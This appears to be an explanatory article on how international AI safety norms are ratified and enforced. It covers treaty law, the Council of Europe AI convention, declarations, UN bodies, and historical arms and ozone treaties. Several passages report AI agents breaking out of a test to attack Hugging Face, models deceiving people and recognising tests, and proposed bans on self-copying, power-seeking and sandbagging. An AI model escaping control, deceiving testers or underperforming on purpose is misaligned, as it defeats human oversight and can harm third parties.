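# Ratifying and enforcing international AI safety norms before an incident

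## What must happen before an international AI rule binds anyone?

International AI safety norms are shared standards of conduct for the states and companies that build or use advanced AI systems. For example, developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and tell governments when a system has escaped control. Some norms are legally binding, but most of those on AI are not. Advocates of binding rules want them early, because a rule written after a disaster comes too late for the people who died in it. Sceptics reply that legislators who have never seen a harm will probably regulate the wrong thing and hold back useful technology. The dispute depends partly on how treaties are made, because many people and institutions must act before an international rule binds anyone, and any of them can delay it.

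### Treaties and their substitutes

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the basic rules for treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A "protocol" or an "accord" can therefore be a treaty if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires its parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligation for a state that has not consented to it, though Article 38 recognizes that a treaty rule can become customary international law and so bind other states too. A country with leading AI developers can therefore avoid being bound by an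 AI treaty, at least for a long while, by not joining it.

Governments usually issue a declaration when they want to state a common aim without taking on a legal duty. Drafters often choose the word for that reason, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, which gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example. A declaration can still be a treaty, as the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong was. A recent declaration on AI is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted on Government.nl. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Sabah. The developers promised, among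 other things, mechanisms for shutting their models down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Non-binding instruments do not change legal requirements, but they can create moral and political incentives to comply, according to *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Negotiators can also use them as first drafts of a binding agreement.

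The Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states, so when OpenAI signs the Paris text, it makes a voluntary public commitment that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. International law mostly reaches companies through states, which take on a duty and then pass laws for the firms on their territory. An AI treaty would depend heavily on these national laws because it would largely concern what private firms build, whereas classic arms control concerned weapons that governments owned.

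European Union regulations, such as the AI Act, don't need ratification by national parliaments. Once the European Parliament and the Council, in which the member governments sit, adopt a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, including those whose governments voted against it. Authorities can fine companies that break it, including foreign companies that sell into the EU. But a developer elsewhere that is willing to give up European customers is largely free of it.

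### From negotiation to penalty

Nobody can compel a state to negotiate. A delegate normally needs "full powers", a document from the home government that authorises him or her to act for it, though presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. Talks can stall because an important state stays away, or because the delegations agree that something should be done but can't agree on the limits. States can work around disagreement over limits with a framework convention, which sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detailed limits to later protocols. They did this for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the more specific Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the Council of Europe chose the same form for its convention on AI. Under this approach, states must negotiate and ratify a second time before any detailed limit binds them.

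Adopting a treaty fixes its wording. All the states that drafted it must consent, unless they adopt it at an international conference. There, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, and the same majority can choose a different rule. If negotiators insist on unanimity, a single delegation can hold out until the others weaken the text. Adoption binds no state, except to procedural clauses such as those on how states join and how the treaty takes effect.

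Signing a treaty does not always bind a state to it. For some agreements, chiefly routine ones between two states, signing is itself consent to be bound. Large multilateral treaties usually require ratification afterwards, and signing one only expresses willingness to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

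If a treaty required states to license every AI training run above a certain size, a state that had signed but not ratified it would not have to license anything. But the state would arguably breach Article 18 of the Vienna Convention if it rushed its developers through enormous training runs so that the treaty would have little left to control when it took effect. The breach is only arguable because the article does not list forbidden acts. A signatory can also end its duty under Article 18 by announcing that it will not join the treaty. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified the treaty and is waiting for it to take effect, provided that this is not unduly delayed. The Convention sets no deadline for ratifying a treaty after signing it, so a state can remain only a signatory for decades.

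Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and national constitutions determine who must approve it. The interval after signature is meant to give a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws that the treaty requires, but it also gives opponents time to work against the treaty. In the United States, the president submits a treaty to the Senate, whose Committee on Foreign Relations may approve it, oppose it or do nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty on which the committee does not act remains before it from one Congress to the next. If the committee reports the treaty but the full Senate does not finish considering it before that Congress ends, it goes back to the committee. The president can ratify the treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present and voting approve it, so 34 senators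 can defeat it if all 100 vote.

The US Senate has stated that it approved the vast majority of the treaties before it without conditions. That record makes approval look easier than it is, because it covers only the treaties that presidents chose to submit. According to the Congressional Research Service, agreements that go to the Senate as treaties have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the era of the Second World War. Most of the rest are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress often authorises these beforehand by ordinary statute.

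A state may also ratify with a reservation, a statement that exempts it from particular provisions, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation contradicts the treaty's object and purpose. A long list of ratifications can therefore include some that are only partial. Delay is common even for treaties with wide support. The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, entered into force in 2014, and the EU and 38 states have joined it. Hungary's prime minister, Péter Magyar, announced that he meant to ratify it only in autumn 2026, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Europa promueve la protección de la mujer* (2026).

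Entry into force is the date from which a treaty binds the states that have ratified it. The negotiators choose the entry threshold, meaning the number or kind of ratifications the treaty needs first. If they don't set one, every negotiating state must consent. A low threshold lets the treaty take effect early, but possibly without the states that matter most. Requiring particular states to ratify avoids that problem but gives each of them a veto. The Vienna Convention took from May 1969 to January 1980 to enter into force. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

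Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally bind a party for acts that took place before it entered into force for that party. If a disaster struck while an AI treaty was still collecting ratifications, nobody could hold a state to it for what had already happened. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime, though any of them can drop out by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

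The next step is domestic law, through which the rule can bind companies. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that many provisions of treaties and executive agreements are not "self-executing" in the United States, meaning that Congress must pass a further law before American courts can enforce them. If a legislature never passes such a law, the state is in breach of its promise to other states, but a developer that ignores the rule has broken no law.

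Somebody must then check what the parties do. The treaty may rely on the parties' own reports, or it may create a committee of experts or a body of inspectors. Under the Istanbul Convention, an independent expert group, GREVIO, holds a dialogue with each government to identify shortcomings, which works reasonably well for governments that are willing to talk. Russian authorities, by contrast, refused to cooperate with the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee and kept its experts from verifying reports of torture in places of detention. Russia left the underlying convention on 1 November 2026, which ended the committee's mandate there, according to UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*.

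Penalties are the weakest part of most treaties. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the other parties may suspend or terminate a treaty after a serious breach. This is a strange punishment for a safety treaty, because one state's recklessness can release the others from restraint. Stronger penalties, such as trade restrictions, have to come from the negotiators or from domestic law, and a state that expects to struggle with compliance has good reason to resist them during drafting. Even a well-written penalty may go unused if no party is willing to confront a powerful offender.

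### Before which incident?

Whether a rule comes before an AI incident depends on what counts as an incident, and the definitions are still new. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, proposed a set in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) that separates actual from potential harm. An event that has caused harm is an incident, a serious incident or a disaster. *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI site, lists the relevant harms as injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could lead to such harm is a hazard. It becomes a serious hazard if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*.

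Under that scheme, an AI system that breaks out of its test environment and damages nothing is a hazard rather than an incident. Lawmakers who want to prevent disasters will surely be interested in such events, so this section defines an incident more broadly, as any event in which an AI system acts outside its permitted limits or causes harm. A disaster is an event with mass casualties or comparable loss.

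"Before any incident" can then describe three situations. In the first, nothing has gone wrong yet, and the case for a rule rests on reasoning, experiments and analogy. In the second, incidents have occurred without large harm, so investigators have something to examine but there are few victims. In the third, a disaster has occurred, and a new rule can prevent only the next one. A rule agreed in either of the first two situations is preventive, since the harm it addresses has not yet happened on a large scale. At the end of 2026, AI had produced incidents but no disaster. Fakti.bg's article *Paul Christiano* outlines the best-known incident, the July attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

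### What holds states back

Ratifying a treaty takes votes, committee time and money, and politicians give these more readily to help people they can see. Alain Berset, who heads the Council of Europe, defended the Istanbul Convention in November 2026 by describing a woman who does not have to face the aftermath of an assault alone. ABC Color reports that some countries now offer victims forensic examinations, medical treatment and psychological support. A government that asks its parliament to ratify a preventive rule on AI has no such person to describe, and won't have one later if the rule works.

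Experts also disagree about the danger. In September 2026, warnings from within the industry revived the debate over whether advanced models could escape human control, as ABC News reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. According to Fakti.bg, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but conceded that he had no quantitative model behind the estimate. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, argue that policymakers focus too much on hypothetical superintelligence and too little on unreliable AI already used in high-stakes settings. Slashdot summarises their article in *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026).

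Their example is a near miss in spring 2026, when American forces reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified the materials on board (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). The story rests on a source who spoke to CNN, and the Slashdot summary describes it as not yet independently verified. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) nevertheless treats it as the real doomsday scenario, and imaginary ones as a distraction for the technology world. None of these people is complacent, but they would presumably draft different treaties. Christiano's fear suggests limiting the most capable systems, while Gebru and Bender's suggests limiting where armies and others may rely on faulty ones. A legislator who cannot tell which of them is right has reasonable grounds to wait.

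Better evidence might settle that disagreement, but fear of losing to rivals can still stop a government that is fully persuaded of the danger. A first mover, meaning a state or company that accepts a restrictive rule before its rivals do, may face delayed products, lost sales or military disadvantage, and rivals outside the treaty have no duty to reciprocate. An entry threshold gives a cautious state some protection, because it can ratify early without taking on the treaty's main duties until enough others have joined. A company that holds back a model on its own has no such protection, and its customers can switch to a competitor the same day.

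## How far have the AI norms agreed before July 2026 got?

By July 2026 governments and companies had produced five main international instruments on AI safety, and campaigners had called for a sixth. Only the Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that states can ratify, and it was not in force in December 2026. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments deal more directly with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but neither is legally binding.

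| Norm | Form | Main dates | Step reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct and reporting framework | Voluntary code of the G7 for AI developers | Code: 30 October 2023. Reporting: from February 2025 | In operation; companies choose whether to report |
| Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration by 28 countries and the EU | 1–2 November 2023 | Complete when issued; nothing to ratify |
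| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Treaty | Adoption: 17 May 2024. Open for signature: 5 September 2024. EU ratification: 15 May 2026 | Not in force; 21 signatories and one of the five necessary ratifications on 23 October 2026 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary commitments by companies | 21 May 2024 | Complete when signed; no legal penalty for breach |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Advisory body and forum for governments | Founding resolution: August 2025. First Dialogue: 6–7 July 2026 | Both at work; next Dialogue in May 2027; neither can make binding rules |
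| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Public appeal to governments | 22 September 2025; deadline at the end of 2026 | No such agreement by November 2026 |

### Declarations and company promises

Governments including the United States and China joined the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It is still rare for both countries to join a text on AI safety. The governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study the risks together, develop national policies suited to them, and meet again. The declaration sets no limits on developers, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. Agreement had weakened by the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

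The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced more exact promises, this time from companies. Sixteen developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, which is a stronger promise than any government made at Bletchley. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, and a company that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment but not a fine.

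The G7 took a third approach, called the Hiroshima process. In its code of conduct, the G7 asks developers to test advanced systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, essentially a common questionnaire on how a company manages risk, and published the first answers that April. Outsiders can now compare companies' answers, although these are self-reported.

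The drafters of the Council of Europe's convention, the one binding instrument, took the Hiroshima code into account and drew inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). However, little of the two texts' content on frontier AI made it into the final wording.

### The treaty and its missing ratifications

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its committee on AI negotiated the convention between June 2022 and March 2024. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

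Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories are the EU, fifteen members of the Council of Europe, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Six of the non-member states that helped draft the text, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed it. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all the G7 members as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed in their own names, so this is true only if the EU's signature counts for them.

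The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, on 15 May 2026 according to the Council of Europe (2026). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty's status, showed no new signatures or ratifications as of 23 October, so the incidents disclosed from July onwards had led to none by then.

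The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. Even if four more states had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Several websites wrongly report that it is already in force. Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, was updated in August 2025 to say that Britain, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. In fact, Britain and Norway had signed but not ratified it, and France had done neither.

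The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. All 27 EU countries are, but none has signed separately. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission took the view that only the Union should become a party. Under EU law, the Union alone may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, and the Commission found that the convention overlaps heavily with the EU's AI Act. The three ratifications must therefore come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, all of which have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

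The Commission did leave open one case in which the EU's member countries would join the convention alongside the Union. It intends to propose this if the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties. The parties will agree that body's voting rules by consensus, but only once the convention is in force, so member countries that joined for this reason would be too late to help it reach the threshold for taking effect.

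The threshold is nevertheless low. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, and those four could bring the convention into force by themselves, so no large country has a veto. The delay must have some other cause, and the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh offers one, which Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises. He calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal. A government that signs benefits immediately, because it can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty. Ratifying requires the usual domestic work, and it would also help to start the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually turn the convention's general wording into firmer expectations.

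Jimoh's explanation is plausible, but ordinary slowness could also account for much of the delay. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime had the same threshold and took from November 2001 to July 2004 to enter into force. The AI convention would match that pace if it took effect in the spring of 2027.

The EU took 20 months to go from signing the Council of Europe's AI convention to ratifying it, and its task was unusually easy. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The member governments followed on 21 April with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Joining required little new law because the EU had already passed the AI Act, through which the Commission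 proposed to carry out the convention. The EU was the first party to ratify, but it had already accepted most of the burden for its own reasons, so its ratification is weak evidence of whether a country without such a law will follow.

### What the convention covers

Parties to the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law at every stage, from design to retirement. Each party must have measures to protect privacy and equality, to make someone accountable for harm, and to let affected people complain. It must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including, "where appropriate", testing systems before their first use.

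The convention's duties are broad, and governments have much freedom in how they meet them. Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may decide that its existing laws are enough. The convention applies existing human rights and human rights obligations to AI and, according to its explanatory report, is not meant to create new ones.

How to treat companies was a central issue. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a welfare system for a ministry. For all other private activity, a party must "address" the risks. It can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones under the explanatory report. A government could therefore ratify the convention and meet its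 duty to address risks from AI developers partly by encouraging them to make promises like those made in Seoul.

Each party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will apply the obligations to private companies or take other measures. According to Overheid.nl, Norway chose to apply the obligations, and so did the EU, through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The United States and Britain had made no such declaration by October 2026, though they can still make one if they ratify.

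The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always held that the treaty should cover private actors. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that PACE also wanted to restrict the use of the national security exemption. PACE called on member states to recognise, when they ratify, that the treaty applies fully to private actors. However, it accepted that drafters with such different legal and political traditions had to settle for general provisions. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* likewise attributes the treatment of public authorities and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

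The choice probably made it easier for countries with very different attitudes to regulation to sign the same text. The drafters expect parties that choose other measures to develop their approach over time. But the option weakens the treaty for advanced AI, since private firms build most of it. The convention bans reservations, except one for federal states whose central governments lack the power to impose some of the duties. The declaration on companies partly serves the same purpose as reservations in other treaties.

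A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a government agency or a private firm carries them out. The convention still covers ordinary policing, and it covers dual-use systems to the extent that people use them for purposes other than national security. It excludes national defence altogether, because the Council of Europe's statute keeps defence out of the organisation's work. The reported near miss between American forces and a Chinese ship in spring 2026 would therefore fall outside the convention even if the United States had ratified it, though other international law would still apply.

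### What it leaves out about frontier AI

The explanatory report states that the convention does not aim to regulate AI technologies "as such". The dangers it lists as examples are discrimination, damage to democratic processes, loss of dignity and autonomy, and repression by governments. Many people have already suffered these harms, but no article of the convention specifically addresses a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control.

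No provision requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, to stop at a risk threshold or to notify foreign governments when a system escapes. Parties must exchange relevant information on serious risks "as appropriate", which leaves the timing and detail to them. They must also consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but a government that considers a ban and decides against it has met that duty. The duty also covers only uses of AI, while proposals on frontier safety often concern how developers train a model or how capable it may become.

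The gap is wider because the convention exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries frontier safety researchers happens at this stage, when a company is training a powerful model or running it only in-house. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. A lawyer could argue that such a test threatened people's privacy and so was not exempt. That argument might well succeed, but it would come after the harm that a preventive rule is meant to avoid.

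Supporters of the convention can fairly answer that it covers catastrophic risk in general terms. A disaster with mass casualties would violate the right to life, and parties must take account of both the severity and the probability of potential impacts. The preamble also allows for later instruments on specific issues, so the parties could add a protocol on frontier AI without starting again. A determined government could build strict domestic rules on this text. But the convention would not oblige less determined governments to do the same, and a government that moves first worries about how those others will act.

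The treaty also leaves enforcement mostly to the parties. Each party must appoint an independent domestic body with enough power, expertise and money to oversee compliance, and must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or fine anyone. Any party may leave on about three months' notice.

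China took no part in drafting the convention, so it cannot sign as Japan and the United States did. Countries that did not help draft it can join only after it enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite them. So even if every signatory ratified the convention, it would at first do nothing to ease American fears of losing to Chinese developers.

### The United Nations

China does have a seat at the United Nations, where every state can take part. In 2024, UN members agreed the Global Digital Compact, which mandated a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's task is to assess the evidence on AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to respond.

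The panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users, and that the technology was advancing faster than scientists and governments could keep up with. The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Johnson in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued there that safety would travel with the technology if countries agreed on how to test systems, measure risks and assign responsibility. He also asked countries to adopt a Child Safety Pledge, under which no company would offer children an AI system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the meeting that tests had shown frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested.

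The UN bodies may help resolve the expert disagreement that gives legislators a reason to wait. A panel with members from many countries can tell a sceptical parliament which dangers are well supported by evidence, and governments may trust it more than they trust a company or a rival state. But neither body can issue binding rules, and the next Dialogue is not until May 2027, in New York. Guterres warned the General Assembly about AI's effects on jobs and global security in 2017, nine years before the first Dialogue met.

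### The missed deadline for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines tried to speed governments up by urging them to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI and to enforce the prohibitions, according to its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. The supporters included ten Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CeSIA organised the call with The Future Society, another non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

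The statement itself was stricter, as it called for the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by that date, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports. Governments had met neither version by November 2026. The Council of Europe's convention prohibits no use of AI outright, and the Paris Declaration of 9 November has no reported system of sanctions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that members of the European Parliament were still calling that month for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. With only weeks left, governments had no realistic prospect of reaching an enforceable agreement before the end of the year.

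Part of the difficulty was that the appeal did not specify the red lines, so it gave governments no text to adopt. Leaving them unspecified presumably made it easier for an economist, a former president and an AI engineer to all sign. An earlier statement was more specific, calling for a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately underperform in tests. Senior Chinese scientists signed it along with Western ones, so experts on both sides of the main rivalry can agree on some candidate red lines.

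The campaigners also set a very short timetable, allowing about 15 months for prohibitions with working enforcement, while the Council of Europe's negotiators took 21 months to agree on general principles. A missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that governments reject red lines in principle. The US position is a more serious obstacle. Transformer predicted at the launch that American opposition would keep the appeal from changing much, and cited the Trump administration's complaint that too many international efforts on AI had promoted "burdensome regulations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the appeal, although some senior employees of those companies did.

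## When have states agreed safety treaties before a disaster?

The campaigners for AI red lines were asking governments for something rare, but states had agreed to several preventive rules on dangerous technology before. European governments renounced gas shells in 1899, when no army used them. Between 1959 and 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, out of orbit and off the ocean floor. Most of these rules have held, but Germany broke the gas declaration in 1915, the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons, and the leading space powers never joined the agreement on the Moon.

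| Treaty | What states feared | Adoption | Entry into force | Did the leading powers join? | Did the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on asphyxiating gas | Shells that spread poison gas | 29 July 1899 | 4 September 1900 | Yes in Europe, though Britain waited until 1907; the United States refused | No; Germany used gas in 1915 and its enemies followed |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military rivalry and nuclear tests in Antarctica | 1 December 1959 | 23 June 1961 | Yes | Yes |
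| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit | 19 December 1966 | 10 October 1967 | Yes | Yes, as far as outsiders know |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 7 December 1970 | 18 May 1972 | Yes, except France | Yes, as far as outsiders know |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Deliberate epidemics | 16 December 1971 | 26 March 1975 | Yes, though China and France waited until 1984 | No; the Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
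| Moon Agreement | A scramble for lunar resources | 5 December 1979 | 11 July 1984 | No | Untested |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Loss of the ozone layer | 22 March 1985 | 22 September 1988 | Yes | It set no limits to break |
| Montreal Protocol | Loss of the ozone layer | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | Yes | Largely |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | Lasers built to blind soldiers | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | Yes, though the United States waited until 2009 | Yes, as far as outsiders know |

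For the space, seabed, biological weapons and Moon treaties, the adoption date is the day the UN General Assembly approved the text. States began signing them days or months later.

### From gas shells to blinding lasers

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited governments to The Hague in 1899 to discuss limits on armaments. In one of the declarations they adopted, the parties promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval historian in the American delegation, opposed it. He argued that nobody had properly tested a gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would be decisive in battle or unusually cruel. He added that people had once condemned firearms and torpedoes in the same terms. Opponents of early AI rules make much the same argument today.

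On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Germany could argue that it had kept to the letter of the 1899 declaration because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain replied with gas that September, and before long both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. By a common estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people in the war. The delegates had banned only the delivery method they could picture, and the other parties had no real way to respond to a breach except by using gas themselves.

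The Antarctic Treaty dealt with a territorial dispute that had already led to gunfire. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, some of which overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The twelve governments that signed the treaty froze the claims, so that nobody had to give one up. They also banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and allowed each other to inspect any station at any time. The treaty could take effect only after all twelve had ratified it, which took about 18 months. When Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, the fighting did not spread to the treaty area.

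The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union had already said in 1963 that they did not intend to orbit such weapons, so the treaty made an existing political promise binding. The ban is narrow, since it allows nuclear missiles to pass through space on their way to a target and allows states to orbit conventional weapons. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, but the United States chose not to treat this as a violation. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

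The Seabed Treaty bans states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. It does not cover missile submarines, which were the part of the undersea arms race that the superpowers cared about.

The Moon Agreement went further than the others because it covered resources as well as weapons. It declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits the parties to set up an international regime for mining them once mining becomes feasible. American space enthusiasts lobbied against it, fearing that it would discourage private investment, and the Senate never approved it. The Soviet Union and China didn't join either. The agreement needed only five ratifications, so it took effect in 1984 without any country that could send a person to the Moon. It still has fewer than twenty parties.

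The Biological Weapons Convention is only partly preventive, because Japan had already used biological weapons when it spread plague in China during the Second World War. The convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. President Nixon had renounced them for the United States in 1969, before the treaty existed, on advice that they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union joined as a founding party and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

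The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and defectors exposed the Soviet programme, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspectors might not have caught the programme early either. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, even though Iran was subject to nuclear inspections. But the International Atomic Energy Agency could then send inspectors, who confirmed a violation. When members of the biological convention discussed a system of checks, the United States rejected it to protect companies' proprietary information, according to the same paper. AI companies could raise the same objection, since an inspector who can verify how a model was trained may also learn how to copy it.

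The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is probably the clearest case of states banning a weapon before it caused a disaster and then keeping to the ban. Several armies were developing lasers that could blind people, and a Chinese manufacturer was showing one at arms fairs that year. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily. The Pentagon announced a policy against blinding weapons shortly before the negotiators met, and cancelled a laser programme soon afterwards. The protocol has no inspections, yet no army is known to have fielded blinding lasers widely.

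### The ozone layer

The ozone agreements are a closer match for AI in one respect, because companies were selling the dangerous product at a profit. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. For the next decade this was a theory backed by laboratory work and models, but the United States still banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

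Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, before anyone had published clear evidence that the ozone layer was thinning. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to join them in banning CFC sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The negotiators could not settle this, so they agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. On 16 May, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments promised to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

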